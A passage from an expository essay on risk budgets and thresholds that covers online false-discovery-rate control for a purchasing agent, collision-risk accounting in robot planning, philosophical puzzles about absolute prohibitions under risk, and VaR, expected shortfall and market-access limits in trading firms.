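So the expected value of *M* is never negative. Since *W* is never negative, E[*V*] is at most α(E[*R*] + 1). The proof allows tests to influence one another, but each *p*-value must be valid given all earlier decisions.

This guarantee concerns a ratio of two averages, whereas the *false discovery rate* is the average of the ratio, E[*V*/*R*], with the ratio set to zero when there are no discoveries. The two can differ widely. Suppose that in half of all months the agent places one order, which is wrong, and in the other half it places 99 orders, all correct. The guaranteed quantity is 0.5/51, or about 1%, because the busy months contain almost all the orders, but the false discovery rate is 50%. Foster and Stine acknowledge that their criterion is weaker.

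*Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) proves that a broader family of such rules does control the false discovery rate if the *p*-values are independent and extra discoveries never lower a later threshold. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives an easily checked version, in which all thresholds so far, including the new one, must add up to no more than α times the number of discoveries (or α, if there are none yet). This would cap the third threshold in the table at 1.3%, and the agent would not place that order.

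### Easy orders can pay for careless ones

By the fourth test in the table, the threshold is 5.88%, so the agent places an order that a single test at 5% would have blocked. Routine reorders make this worse. If an agent places 95 of them correctly and then pays fraudsters five times, its error rate is exactly 5%, although its last five decisions were all wrong.

Ramdas and colleagues call this "piggybacking". They simulated 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which few were. The error rate among recent discoveries jumped after the switch, even though the method controls the rate over the whole sequence. Their remedy is to limit a rate in which old discoveries gradually stop counting:

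$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{t} d^{\,T-t}\,V_t}{\sum_{t} d^{\,T-t}\,R_t}\right] \le \alpha$$

Here *R*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if test *t* led to a discovery, *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if that discovery was false, and *T* is the current test. With *d* at 0.99, as in the simulation, a discovery made 100 tests ago counts for about 37% of a new one. Giving older discoveries less weight made the jump much smaller, but also caused more real effects to be missed in the second half.

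The analyst can also give each test a weight. A high weight makes a discovery easier but earns less budget, which should discourage analysts from building up budget on results they already expect. But the analyst chooses the weights, and in the paper's simulations the analyst did better by giving real effects a low weight, because most were strong enough to pass anyway and then earned more budget. An agent that knows which orders are routine could likewise build up budget by giving them low weights.

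The opposite problem is "alpha-death", in which repeated failures shrink the budget until almost nothing can pass. If an agent risks half its budget each time, ten failures in a row leave a budget of only about 0.005%. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that the analyst stop testing for a while and restart with a fresh budget once the old discoveries carry little weight. This protects the recent error rate but not the rate since the beginning, because if no real effects exist, every restart adds another chance of a false discovery.

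### When the tests are related

Independence is a lot to ask of a purchasing agent, since one fraudster may be behind several sellers. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, replace *p*-values with *e*-values. An *e*-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the order is wrong, given the earlier decisions. The agent places the order if the *e*-value is at least 1/*a*<sub>*t*</sub>, which happens with probability at most *a*<sub>*t*</sub> for a wrong order. The check is

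$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} \frac{a_j}{R_{j-1}+1} \le \alpha$$

where *R*<sub>*j*−1</sub> is the number of discoveries before test *j*. A false discovery at test *j* adds one divided by the final number of discoveries to the error rate. That final number is at least *R*<sub>*j*−1</sub> + 1, so the charges are never too low on average, even if the tests are related.

Discoveries no longer refill the budget, but they still reduce how much of it later tests use. After 95 routine reorders, a test with a threshold as loose as 50% uses only about 0.5 percentage points of the 5% budget. Zhang and colleagues make the agent risk a smaller share of its budget after each discovery, which slows piggybacking without ruling it out. They also offer versions with fading memory to counter alpha-death.

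*False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* (2026) gives a method that allows any dependence among the *p*-values, even when each is valid only on its own, but the number of tests must be fixed in advance. The method divides each threshold by a correction that grows along the sequence. With 100 tests, the correction rises from 1 for the first to about 5.2 for the last.

Evidence can also keep arriving within a single test, as when an agent reads a seller's reviews until it decides it has seen enough. *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (2025) addresses the case where both the tests and the data for each test arrive over time. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) shows that choosing when to stop can break an error guarantee. It constructs two *p*-values that are independent at every fixed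 time and individually valid whenever the analyst stops. The standard method for testing a batch of hypotheses can still exceed its error rate if the analyst uses the data to pick a single stopping time for both.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) applies this kind of budget to AI systems that test scientific hypotheses, which can run far more tests than a person would. The budget limits false discoveries only if the evidence is sound. *CADS* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose biological experiments, points out that a different decision rule can't repair contaminated measurements. Likewise, if a fraudster fakes a seller's reviews, the *p*-values will be too low, and the agent can stay within its budget while far more than 5% of its orders are wrong.

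## What counts as one decision

An agent that needs ten office chairs can place one order or ten, and a sound check should allow the same total risk either way. Whether it does depends on how it handles small risks. A threshold ignores any risk below a set level, while a charge counts every risk.

Suppose the purchasing agent's owner blocks any order with more than a 0.1% chance of a serious error. A single order with a 0.5% risk is blocked. If the agent can divide it into ten orders with a 0.05% risk each, all ten pass, and the office bears almost the same risk. If each order's risk is instead charged against a risk budget, the ten small orders use a total of 0.5%, the same as the large one.

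Repeated actions cause the same problem even if nobody splits a decision into parts. If each action carries an independent risk of 0.09%, every action passes the threshold, but twelve of them together exceed a 1% limit. A threshold keeps the total within a limit only if something else caps the number of actions, as the assumed maximum of 100 failure conditions does for aircraft.

### Step size in robot planning

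Charges can go wrong in the opposite direction. If a planner calculates them carelessly, cutting an action into smaller pieces makes the total grow.

A robot drifts a little from its planned path because its motors and sensors are imperfect. Suppose its planner must keep the chance of a collision during the trip at or below 1%. Many planners choose a series of waypoints along the path and estimate the chance of a collision at each one. Some then add these chances, while others treat the waypoints as independent, multiply the chances of avoiding a collision at each one, and subtract the product from 1.

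*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) shows that both estimates become useless as the waypoints get closer together. In the paper's model, every point on a path has at least a small chance ε of collision. With *k* waypoints, adding these chances gives at least *k*ε, which grows without limit. Multiplying the chances of avoiding collision and subtracting the result from 1 gives at least 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>, which approaches 1. With enough waypoints, both estimates exceed the 1% limit even for a very safe path.

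Adding up the chances of contact at each waypoint overstates the risk of a trip when it counts the same collision more than once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot veers into a wall at the start and then scrapes along it for the whole trip. The chance of contact is 1% at every waypoint, but the chance for the whole trip is also 1%, because it is the same collision each time.

| Waypoints | Adding | Multiplying | True chance |
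|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000% | 99.996% | 1% |

On one of Janson and colleagues' simulated courses, the true chance of a collision averaged 1.01%. Adding the chances of collision at each step gave an estimate of 22.67%, and multiplying the chances of avoiding one at each step gave 20.35%. A planner that uses such figures takes a longer route than necessary or finds no acceptable route at all. The detour may be short, because in their model a slightly wider berth reduces the risk a lot, but it can be long if the wider berth rules out passing through a gap.

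Using fewer waypoints reduces double counting but can miss an obstacle between two of them. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) states that, for this reason, none of these methods reliably errs in one direction.

A charge that doesn't depend on step size has to cover only new risk. Let each step, including the movement between waypoints, carry the chance that the first collision happens during that step. Only one step can contain the first collision, so

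$$\sum_i \Pr[\text{first collision in step } i] = \Pr[\text{any collision}]$$

Splitting a step in two divides its charge between the two parts and leaves the total unchanged. In the wall example, the first step has a charge of 1% and the others have none.

The risk at each waypoint is hard to calculate. One approximation uses the chance of a collision there given that the robot was clear at the previous waypoint. On the same course it gave 2.04%, which is much closer, but Janson and colleagues found it could still be off by a factor of five or more. Their own method simulates whole trips instead of calculating a separate risk for each waypoint. It simulates many near-disasters and gives them less weight in the count, because ordinary simulation would need far more runs to measure a 1% risk accurately. It then enlarges or shrinks the obstacles on the planner's map until the chosen path has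 about the permitted risk. This took roughly five to ten seconds per plan, not counting preparation. The result applies to a complete path, so an overseer who sees only the next movement couldn't use it.

Later planners differ on whether to add up the risks at each waypoint. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) still adds them up but moves some of the allowance from one waypoint to another. That helps when equal shares are wasteful, but it doesn't remove the double counting. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) calls such sums overly conservative and instead compares the risk at each position with the bound. This threshold limits the risk at each position, but not over the whole trip. A robot that passes ten obstacles, with an independent 1% risk at each, can meet a 1% bound everywhere and still have a 9.6% chance of hitting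 something.

### Two skiers

Moral philosophers face a similar problem with absolute prohibitions, which no benefit can outweigh. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) gives the best-known example. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless someone shoots that skier first. Killing a deliberate attacker to save the ten is right, but killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, and the skiers may not know they are about to cause an avalanche.

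Suppose shooting is permissible only if the shooter is at least 95% certain of guilt. The shooter is 96% certain about each skier, and the two cases are independent. The chance that both are guilty is 0.96², or about 92%. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An act is permissible if its chance of killing an innocent person is at most 5%, and impermissible if the chance is higher.
2. Each shot has a 4% chance of killing an innocent person, so each is permissible whether or not the shooter fires the other.
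3. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not one does the other, doing both is permissible.
4. So shooting both skiers is permissible.
5. But shooting both has a chance of nearly 8% of killing an innocent person, so it is impermissible.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls the third premise "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The words "whether or not" are essential. A technician might disarm a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. This isn't a counterexample to the premise, because cutting the red wire is not permissible if the technician also cuts the blue one. The two shots don't affect each other in this way.

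A defender of the threshold could reject the fifth step by applying the threshold only to separate shots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the standard reply, which is to imagine a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. That one shot has a risk of nearly 8%. It would be strange if shooting both skiers were permissible with two bullets but not with one.

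### Huemer's three options

Huemer argues that anyone who believes in an absolute prohibition has to choose among three views of risk, and that all of them fail.

Under zero tolerance, an act is wrong if it has any chance of breaking the prohibition. That makes almost every act wrong, since anything a person does might break some forgotten promise. Under maximal tolerance, the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain, which is almost never. A threshold avoids both extremes but leads to the problem in the skiers case.

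The problem also affects absolute priorities for doing good. Suppose a donor thinks creating a great work of art matters more than any amount of poverty relief. Two artists each need $10,000, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. If the donor judges the gifts separately, both should go to the poor, but if the donor judges them together, both should go to the artists because the combined chance of a masterpiece passes the threshold.

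Huemer solves this by giving up absolute priority and weighing each risk in proportion to its probability. If a violation that is certain to happen has weight *W*, a 4% risk of one has weight 0.04*W*. Shooting both skiers then has a weight of about 0.08*W*, however many bullets it takes. Because the weights add up, dividing the act makes no difference. But as with the price on harm described earlier, enough benefit can justify any amount of risk, which an absolutist can't accept.

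### Adding up risks over a lifetime

An absolutist could instead apply the threshold to sequences of acts, using a running-total check. After the first shot, the second would take the total above 5%, so the marksman must hold fire.

Huemer objects that no criminal justice system could satisfy it. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.005%, a thousandth of the 5% threshold. If they convict a million defendants who are all close to that level, they will punish about 50 innocent people. To keep the chance of even one wrongful conviction below 5%, the average chance of innocence would have to be about one in 20 million.

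Counting each juror's risks separately doesn't help much. One jury could convict at 95% certainty, while another would need 99% because its jurors had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. The verdict would then depend on the jurors' past cases.

These objections are strong against a 5% limit on the chance of any wrongful conviction, but weaker against aggregate limits in general. A state could accept a certain number of wrongful convictions and apply to every defendant one standard of proof strict enough to stay near that number. An absolutist can't endorse this, because the state would be knowingly accepting that it will punish innocent people.

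A limit on a whole sequence can also leave no permissible option. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) describes thirty patients who each need one of two drugs. Drug A has a 90% chance of suiting each patient, and drug B suits the patients drug A would harm. Giving everyone drug A is the safest choice, but has about a 96% chance of harming at least one patient. Even a limit that allowed a 95% chance of harming someone would forbid every combination of treatments.

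### Limits owed to each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch respond to the skier example by arguing that the prohibition protects individuals. Each skier can object if his own risk of being shot while innocent is more than 5%, but neither skier's risk is that high. On their view, nobody has a claim against the combined 8% risk, so the marksman may shoot both skiers, whether he uses one bullet or two.

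The reply works for the skiers, but it doesn't cover repeated risks to the same person. Lee-Stronach imagines a patient who needs three treatments. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing harm, each is under a 5% threshold, although the total risk to the patient is 5.9%. Adding up the risks to each patient would fix this, but then the result again depends on how we divide conduct into acts, and someone has to decide what period the total covers.

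Huemer's harder case involves different numbers of victims. A soldier can end a war, and save many times more lives than it costs, in any of three ways:

- Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- Bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent, and otherwise all are combatants.
- Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

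A threshold of 10% risk per person forbids only shooting the brother. Destroying one of the ten cities, chosen at random, is certain to kill a million innocent people, but each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk beforehand. Per-person limits can prevent anyone from bearing an unfair share of a risk, but they don't limit the number of victims.

### Tarsney's threshold

Critics also complain that any threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives one from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. If a coin is fair, a ticket that pays $2 on tails dominates one that pays $1 on heads.

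Suppose someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house that day. An absolutist ranks keeping a promise highest and breaking one lowest. If there was no promise, the game is better than painting. Let *q* be the chance that there was a promise. Painting turns out at least as well as an enjoyable game with probability *q*, because that happens only if painting keeps a promise. Going to the game does so with probability 1 − *q*. Painting is also certain to avoid the worst outcome, so it dominates exactly when

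$$q \ge 1-q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q \ge 50\%$$

If the game has a one-in-three chance of disappointing, the condition becomes *q* ≥ ⅔(1 − *q*), and the threshold falls to 40%.

This explains where a threshold could come from, but 50% is far too high for serious wrongs. A 50% threshold would let a judge punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that absolutists may want a stricter rule and treats this rule as a minimum.

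To deal with the skiers, Tarsney proposes that only the risk of each single choice counts. A combination of choices is permissible if each choice in it is, whatever the total risk. Shooting both skiers with one bullet still involves two choices if the marksman could also have shot either skier alone. But if the marksman can only hit both or neither, there is just one choice, with a risk of nearly 8%, and the marksman has to let twenty people die. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

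Tarsney also explains why an absolutist may have to accept something like it. The argument starts with a person who runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, which seems permissible. It then seems permissible for 1,000 people to do the same independently, or for one person to do it 1,000 times in a lifetime. That person could also take all the risks at once, by pressing 1,000 buttons or a master button that does the same thing. The next step removes the separate buttons, leaving only the master button. The last step links the risks so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and reveals their names. The person is now killing ten known innocents to save 10,000 people, which an absolutist must forbid.

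An absolutist has to object at some point in the series of cases. Objecting to 1,000 risks in one lifetime would mean that people have a "moral risk budget", which Tarsney finds implausible. Tarsney thinks the least bad place to object is where the separate buttons disappear and 1,000 choices become one. Before that point, every choice is permitted, although together they have about a 99.996% chance of killing at least one innocent person. This keeps the threshold for each choice but sets no limit on the total risk.

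### Lee-Stronach's priorities

Lee-Stronach tries to keep absolute priorities without a fixed limit on each act. In the main example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. The official believes no amount of passenger satisfaction can justify a pedestrian's death. The rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected harm to pedestrians and use passenger satisfaction only to break ties.

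Expected harm counts every risk, so dividing a decision doesn't change the total. But even the smallest difference in risk then outweighs any benefit to passengers. To avoid this, Lee-Stronach lets the official ignore an outcome that is much less likely than its most likely alternative, for example when the odds are below 1 to 99. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls ignoring improbable outcomes "discounting" and notes that, with it, absolutist theories can guide decisions about risk.

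In Lee-Stronach's example, an official is deciding whether to raise a limit. Raising it has a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and keeping it has a 45% chance of causing 2 units. The expected harms are 1 and 0.9, so the official should keep the current limit. But if the official discounts the 0.1% chance to zero, raising the limit has the lower expected harm, so the official raises it. If the limit were raised in 1,000 independent decisions like this one, the probability of causing the larger harm at least once would be about 63%.

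Lee-Stronach sensibly argues that the cutoff should be whichever works best as a general policy, given limited time and information. By that standard, discounting needs further justification in this example, because it leads to choosing the option with more expected harm.

Whether a risk falls below the cutoff also depends on how the official describes it. Suppose there is a 0.8% chance that pedestrians will be careless only on weekdays and a 0.8% chance that they will be careless only at weekends. The official would ignore either risk alone but not the combined 1.6%. Lee-Stronach proposes deciding first which risks matter morally. If weekend traffic mainly endangers children, the official may need to consider it separately. If the concern is whether anyone dies, the official should add the two risks together. Either description gives a consistent answer, but someone has to choose which to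 use.

A later paper, Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the problem is general. If a theory judges each act by a fixed standard, without comparing it to the alternatives, and permits some risks but not others, it will sometimes judge the same conduct differently depending on whether we describe that conduct as many acts or as one. One solution the paper defends is to cap the moral value of doing good.

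The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with numbers. Saving lives is worth at most 100 in total, however many lives there are, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing an innocent person for certain is then never worthwhile, but a risk of up to 10% can be. If the ceiling covers all the lives that someone ever saves, it also limits the total risk. Each act is worthwhile only if

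$$\text{value gained} > 1000 \times \text{risk of killing}$$

The gains can't add up to more than 100, so the risks can't add up to more than 10%. But if the ceiling resets with each act, a person can take a risk of almost 10% every time, and nothing limits the total risk. The drawback of a lifelong ceiling is that saving someone counts for less if the rescuer has already saved many others. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that this needs a justification.

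### The self-torturer

Risks have probabilities that can be added up, but in the philosopher Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer, no single step seems to do any harm.

A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. Every week, the money seems worth taking. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly return it all to go back to 0.

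A threshold that ignores differences he can't feel lets every step pass. A charge based on the same comparison fails too, because it is zero at every step. Yet if *P*(*i*) is the pain at setting *i*, the steps have to add up to the whole difference:

$$P(1000)-P(0)=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\big[P(i)-P(i-1)\big]$$

If pain has a definite size at every setting, some step must add at least a thousandth of the total, even though the person can't feel the increase. Someone could reply that pain has no exact size, but then no amounts of harm assigned to the separate steps can add up to the agony at the end.

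Comparing each pain setting with 0 works better than comparing it with the one before. The self-torturer in Quinn's puzzle can't tell setting 60 from 61, but he may easily tell 60 from 0. Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it.

If he planned to stop at 60, he will find it hard to stop when he gets there, because the next $10,000 looks as good as all the earlier payments and 61 would have been an equally reasonable place to stop. To keep to the plan, he has to treat his earlier decision as binding even though one more step seems better. A budget of 60 steps would stop him at that point. But the budget counts steps of the dial rather than pain, so it protects him only if he has tried setting 60 and knows that he can live with it.

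## Risk limits in trading firms

A purchasing agent usually knows the price of an order when placing it, but a trader who buys shares doesn't know how much, if anything, the firm will lose on them, because that depends on how the price moves afterwards. Trading firms therefore limit an estimate of possible losses and convert that limit, level by level, into a test for a single order.

The usual estimate is value-at-risk (VaR), the tail quantile mentioned at the start. For a loss *L* and a confidence level α, it is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 1 − α chance of exceeding:

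$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{\ell : \Pr[L > \ell] \le 1-\alpha\}$$

If a desk's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $1 million, the desk should lose more than $1 million on only two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. VaR doesn't depend on how much the desk loses on those days.

### From the board to a single order

Suppose a board accepts a 1% chance of losing more than $50 million in a quarter. The firm has five desks with two traders each, and one of the traders holds a single stock. The firm could convert the board's tolerance into limits like this:

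| Level | Limit | What the conversion assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Board | $50 million a quarter | |
| Firm | $6.3 million daily VaR | Losses are normally distributed around zero and independent from day to day |
| Each desk | $2.8 million daily VaR | Desks' results are independent |
| Each trader | $2.0 million daily VaR | Traders' results are independent |
| Position in the stock | $43 million | The stock's daily standard deviation stays at 2% |

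A quarter has about 63 trading days. If daily losses are independent, the standard deviation of the quarterly total is about √63, or 7.9, times that of one day's loss, so a quarterly limit of about $50 million gives the firm a daily limit of $6.3 million. The desk and trader limits follow from the same square-root rule. For a normal distribution, 99% VaR is about 2.33 standard deviations. For a stock with a daily standard deviation of about 2%, that is 4.65% of the position, so a $43 million position uses the trader's whole limit of about $2 million. If the trader already holds $42 million, an order for another $1 million passes and an order for $2 million fails.

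The ten traders' limits add up to about $20 million, roughly three times the firm's limit of $6.3 million. If the firm divided its limit equally, each trader would get $0.63 million and the firm would normally use less than a third of its limit. But the larger limits work only if the traders' results are independent. If every pair of traders has a correlation of 0.5, the firm's VaR is $14.8 million when all ten are at their limits. Correlations often rise in a crisis because many holders sell the same assets at once.

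A trader can also break a limit without trading. If the stock's standard deviation doubles to 4%, the $43 million position has a VaR of $4 million. A check on new orders can't prevent that, so the firm also needs a rule for how quickly the trader must sell, and selling quickly in a falling market can be expensive. VaR also depends on the model used to calculate it. In 2012, a unit of JPMorgan roughly halved its reported VaR by changing models, and it lost about $6 billion that same year.

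A daily VaR limit also does not stop losses from building up. A desk with a $2.8 million VaR could lose $2.5 million on each of ten days, $25 million in all, without ever exceeding its VaR. Many firms therefore add a stop-loss limit, which makes a desk cut its positions once its losses reach a set total. A stop-loss limit has the same weakness as a budget monitor that records costs afterwards. If the price falls sharply overnight, the desk's losses can be far beyond the limit by morning.

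### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

To calculate VaR, a firm typically has to revalue its whole portfolio under many possible price changes, which is too slow to repeat for every order in electronic trading. The systems that send orders use simpler limits on amounts, such as the $43 million above.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires such checks of brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one. It introduced this requirement, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Before the rule, some customers' orders went to exchanges under a broker's name without passing through the broker's controls.

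*Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a broker's system to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The system must also reject orders whose price or size is outside set ranges, and orders that look like duplicates. The price, size and duplicate checks catch typing errors and faulty programs, which can do a lot of damage well before a customer reaches the credit threshold.

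The SEC expects the threshold test to count orders when they are entered, not only when they are executed. An open order therefore reserves part of the threshold, so a customer with a $10 million threshold, $6 million of purchased shares and $3 million of open orders can't place a new order for $2 million.

With limited exceptions, the broker, not the customer, must control these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, recommends basing that certification on periodic tests of the controls. The rule lets the broker set the thresholds, and checks with thresholds set too high won't stop anything.

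The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty program turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders within 45 minutes, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The program therefore kept buying and selling while the account held billions of dollars of stock.

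### When desk limits don't add up

Even if every desk stays within its VaR limit, the firm's VaR can be larger than the sum of the limits. Suppose each of two desks makes a loan that has a 4% chance of losing 100, independently of the other. At the 95% level, each loan has a VaR of 0, because the chance of losing anything is below 5%. The chance that at least one of them fails is

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%$$

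which is above 5%, so their combined VaR is 100. Two desks with limits of zero can both make their loans, and the firm ends up with a VaR of 100.

Expected shortfall (ES) avoids this problem. It is the average loss over the worst 1 − α of outcomes:

$$\text{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \text{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so its ES is 80. For both loans together, there is a 0.16% chance of losing 200, and a loss of 100 fills the other 4.84%:

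$$\frac{0.16\% \times 200 + 4.84\% \times 100}{5\%} = 103.2$$

This is less than 160, the sum of the two separate figures. The combined ES can never exceed the sum of the loans' separate ES figures. It is the average combined loss over the 5% of outcomes that are worst for the two loans together, which equals the first loan's average loss over those outcomes plus the second's. Neither average can be higher than that loan's own ES, which is its average loss over the 5% of outcomes that are worst for that loan alone.

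Mathematicians call this property subadditivity. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) lists it as one of four properties that a sound measure of risk should have. The other three are that doubling every position doubles the risk, that a portfolio that always loses more than another has at least as much risk, and that adding cash reduces the risk by the amount added. VaR has these three but is not always subadditive. A bank could therefore reduce its reported risk by splitting itself up. If it held the same two loans in separate subsidiaries, it would report two VaRs of 0 instead of one of 100.

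With a subadditive risk measure such as expected shortfall (ES), a firm stays within its overall limit if the desks' limits add up to no more than that limit and every desk stays within its own. This holds however the desks' losses are related, but the firm gives up the larger desk limits that diversification would allow.

Researchers disagree about how often VaR fails to be subadditive in practice. Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, find that it is subadditive in most practical applications, and conclude that a firm needn't choose a more complicated measure just to guarantee subadditivity. VaR is always subadditive for jointly normal losses at the usual confidence levels. It isn't subadditive for the loans because their losses are rare and all-or-nothing.

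A better reason to prefer ES is that it responds to the size of rare losses. If each loan could lose 1,000 instead of 100, its VaR would still be 0 but its ES would rise from 80 to 800. But ES depends on the outcomes about which a firm has the least data. At the 97.5% level, a year of daily results contains only about six days in the tail.

### The Basel rules

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, adopted expected shortfall (ES) in the market-risk rules it finalized in January 2019, which set how much capital a bank needs to absorb trading losses. A bank that uses its own models must now calculate ES at the 97.5% level. The earlier rules used value at risk (VaR) at 99%. For normally distributed losses, the two are almost equal (2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations), so the change mainly affects portfolios with a larger risk of extreme losses. The rules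 still use VaR to test the models because it is easy to count the days when losses exceeded it.

The market-risk rules were due to start in January 2023, but by the end of September 2025 they were in effect in just under 40% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions, compared with around 80% for the credit-risk rules (Basel Committee, 2025).

In Britain, most of the rules start in January 2027 and those for banks' own market-risk models start in January 2028, according to HM Treasury. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026) attributes the extra year to uncertainty about when other countries would act.

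According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the EU plans to apply an adjusted version of the Basel III market risk rules for three years from January 2027, with a multiplier that offsets the extra capital for affected banks. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) instead describes a postponement. The European Parliament and the member states had up to six months from June 2026 to object to the plan.

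US regulators proposed a new version in March 2026 that departs from the Basel text. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that the central bank should finalize its rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

Even where the new rules apply, a bank can choose a standardized approach instead of ES, using formulas and risk weights set by regulators. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that the Bank of Montreal and UBS have done so. Risk managers interviewed for Wilkes's *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (2026) expect reforms modelled on the US version to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly. The theoretical case for ES has therefore changed the international rules more than it has changed how banks calculate capital.

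### Dividing the firm's risk among its desks

A firm can use Euler allocation to work out how much of its total risk comes from each desk. Each desk's share is based on how much the firm's risk would change if that desk grew slightly. The desks' separate VaRs can't be used as shares because they usually add up to more than the total.

Let *x*<sub>*i*</sub> be the size of desk *i* and ρ(*x*) the firm's risk. If doubling every desk doubles the risk, and the same holds for any other factor *t*, then ρ(*tx*) = *t*ρ(*x*). Differentiating both sides with respect to *t* and setting *t* to 1 gives

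$$\rho(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial x_i}$$

so the shares add up exactly to the total. When the risk measure is ES, a desk's share is its average loss in the outcomes that are worst for the firm. Each of the two loans above has a share of 51.6.

Suppose desk A has a VaR of $3 million and desk B has one of $4 million, with normally distributed losses. The table shows how A's share changes when only B trades:

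| Desk B's position | Firm's VaR | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to A's | $5.00 million | $1.80 million | $3.20 million |
| Unrelated to A's, but twice as large | $8.54 million | $1.05 million | $7.49 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 with A's | $6.08 million | $2.47 million | $3.62 million |
| Correlation of −0.9 with A's | $1.84 million | −$0.98 million | $2.82 million |

In the last row, desk A's share is negative because its position now hedges desk B's, so slightly increasing A's position would reduce the firm's risk.

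These shares make poor limits for individual traders. If A's share may not exceed $2 million, A breaks the limit in the third row without doing anything. A desk has more control over its own VaR, although volatility can still change it. A firm could therefore limit each desk's own VaR and use the shares to charge desks for capital, much like the price on harm described earlier.

The shares can also understate the effect of a large trade, because they measure the effect of a small one. In the first row, each extra $1 million of VaR at desk A adds about $0.6 million to the firm's. If desk A doubled in size, the firm's VaR would rise by $2.2 million, not the $1.8 million implied by that rate. For a large trade, the check therefore has to recalculate the firm's VaR. If several desks trade at once, it also has to reserve part of the limit for each trade before it tests the next, as with agents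 that share a budget.

### Do VaR limits make the worst losses larger?

A trader who wants to earn as much as possible within a VaR limit may protect the firm against moderate losses but leave it exposed to extreme ones. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) finds that investors with such a limit often choose more exposure to risky assets than investors without one, and lose more when losses occur. In the paper's model, the investor trades continuously until a fixed date, and the VaR limit applies to wealth on that date, as forecast at the start.

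A small example shows why. An investor with $100 may have at most a 5% chance of ending the year with less than $100. The investor can buy claims that each pay $1 in only one kind of year:

| | Good year (76%) | Poor year (20%) | Crash (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a claim | $0.60 | $0.25 | $0.15 |
| Final wealth with no limit | $126.67 | $80.00 | $26.67 |
| Final wealth with the VaR limit | $118.75 | $100.00 | $25.00 |
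| Final wealth with a limit on expected loss | $116.67 | $100.00 | $33.33 |

The investor values equal percentage gains equally, so without a limit the best plan is to spend $76, $20 and $4 on the three kinds of claim, in proportion to their probabilities. This plan has a 24% chance of a loss. To meet the VaR limit, the investor must spend $25 on claims for a poor year, taking the extra $5 from the other two kinds. The chance of a loss falls to 4%, but the loss in a crash grows from $73.33 to $75. A loss only in a crash is too unlikely to breach the limit, and protection against a crash is expensive for its probability.

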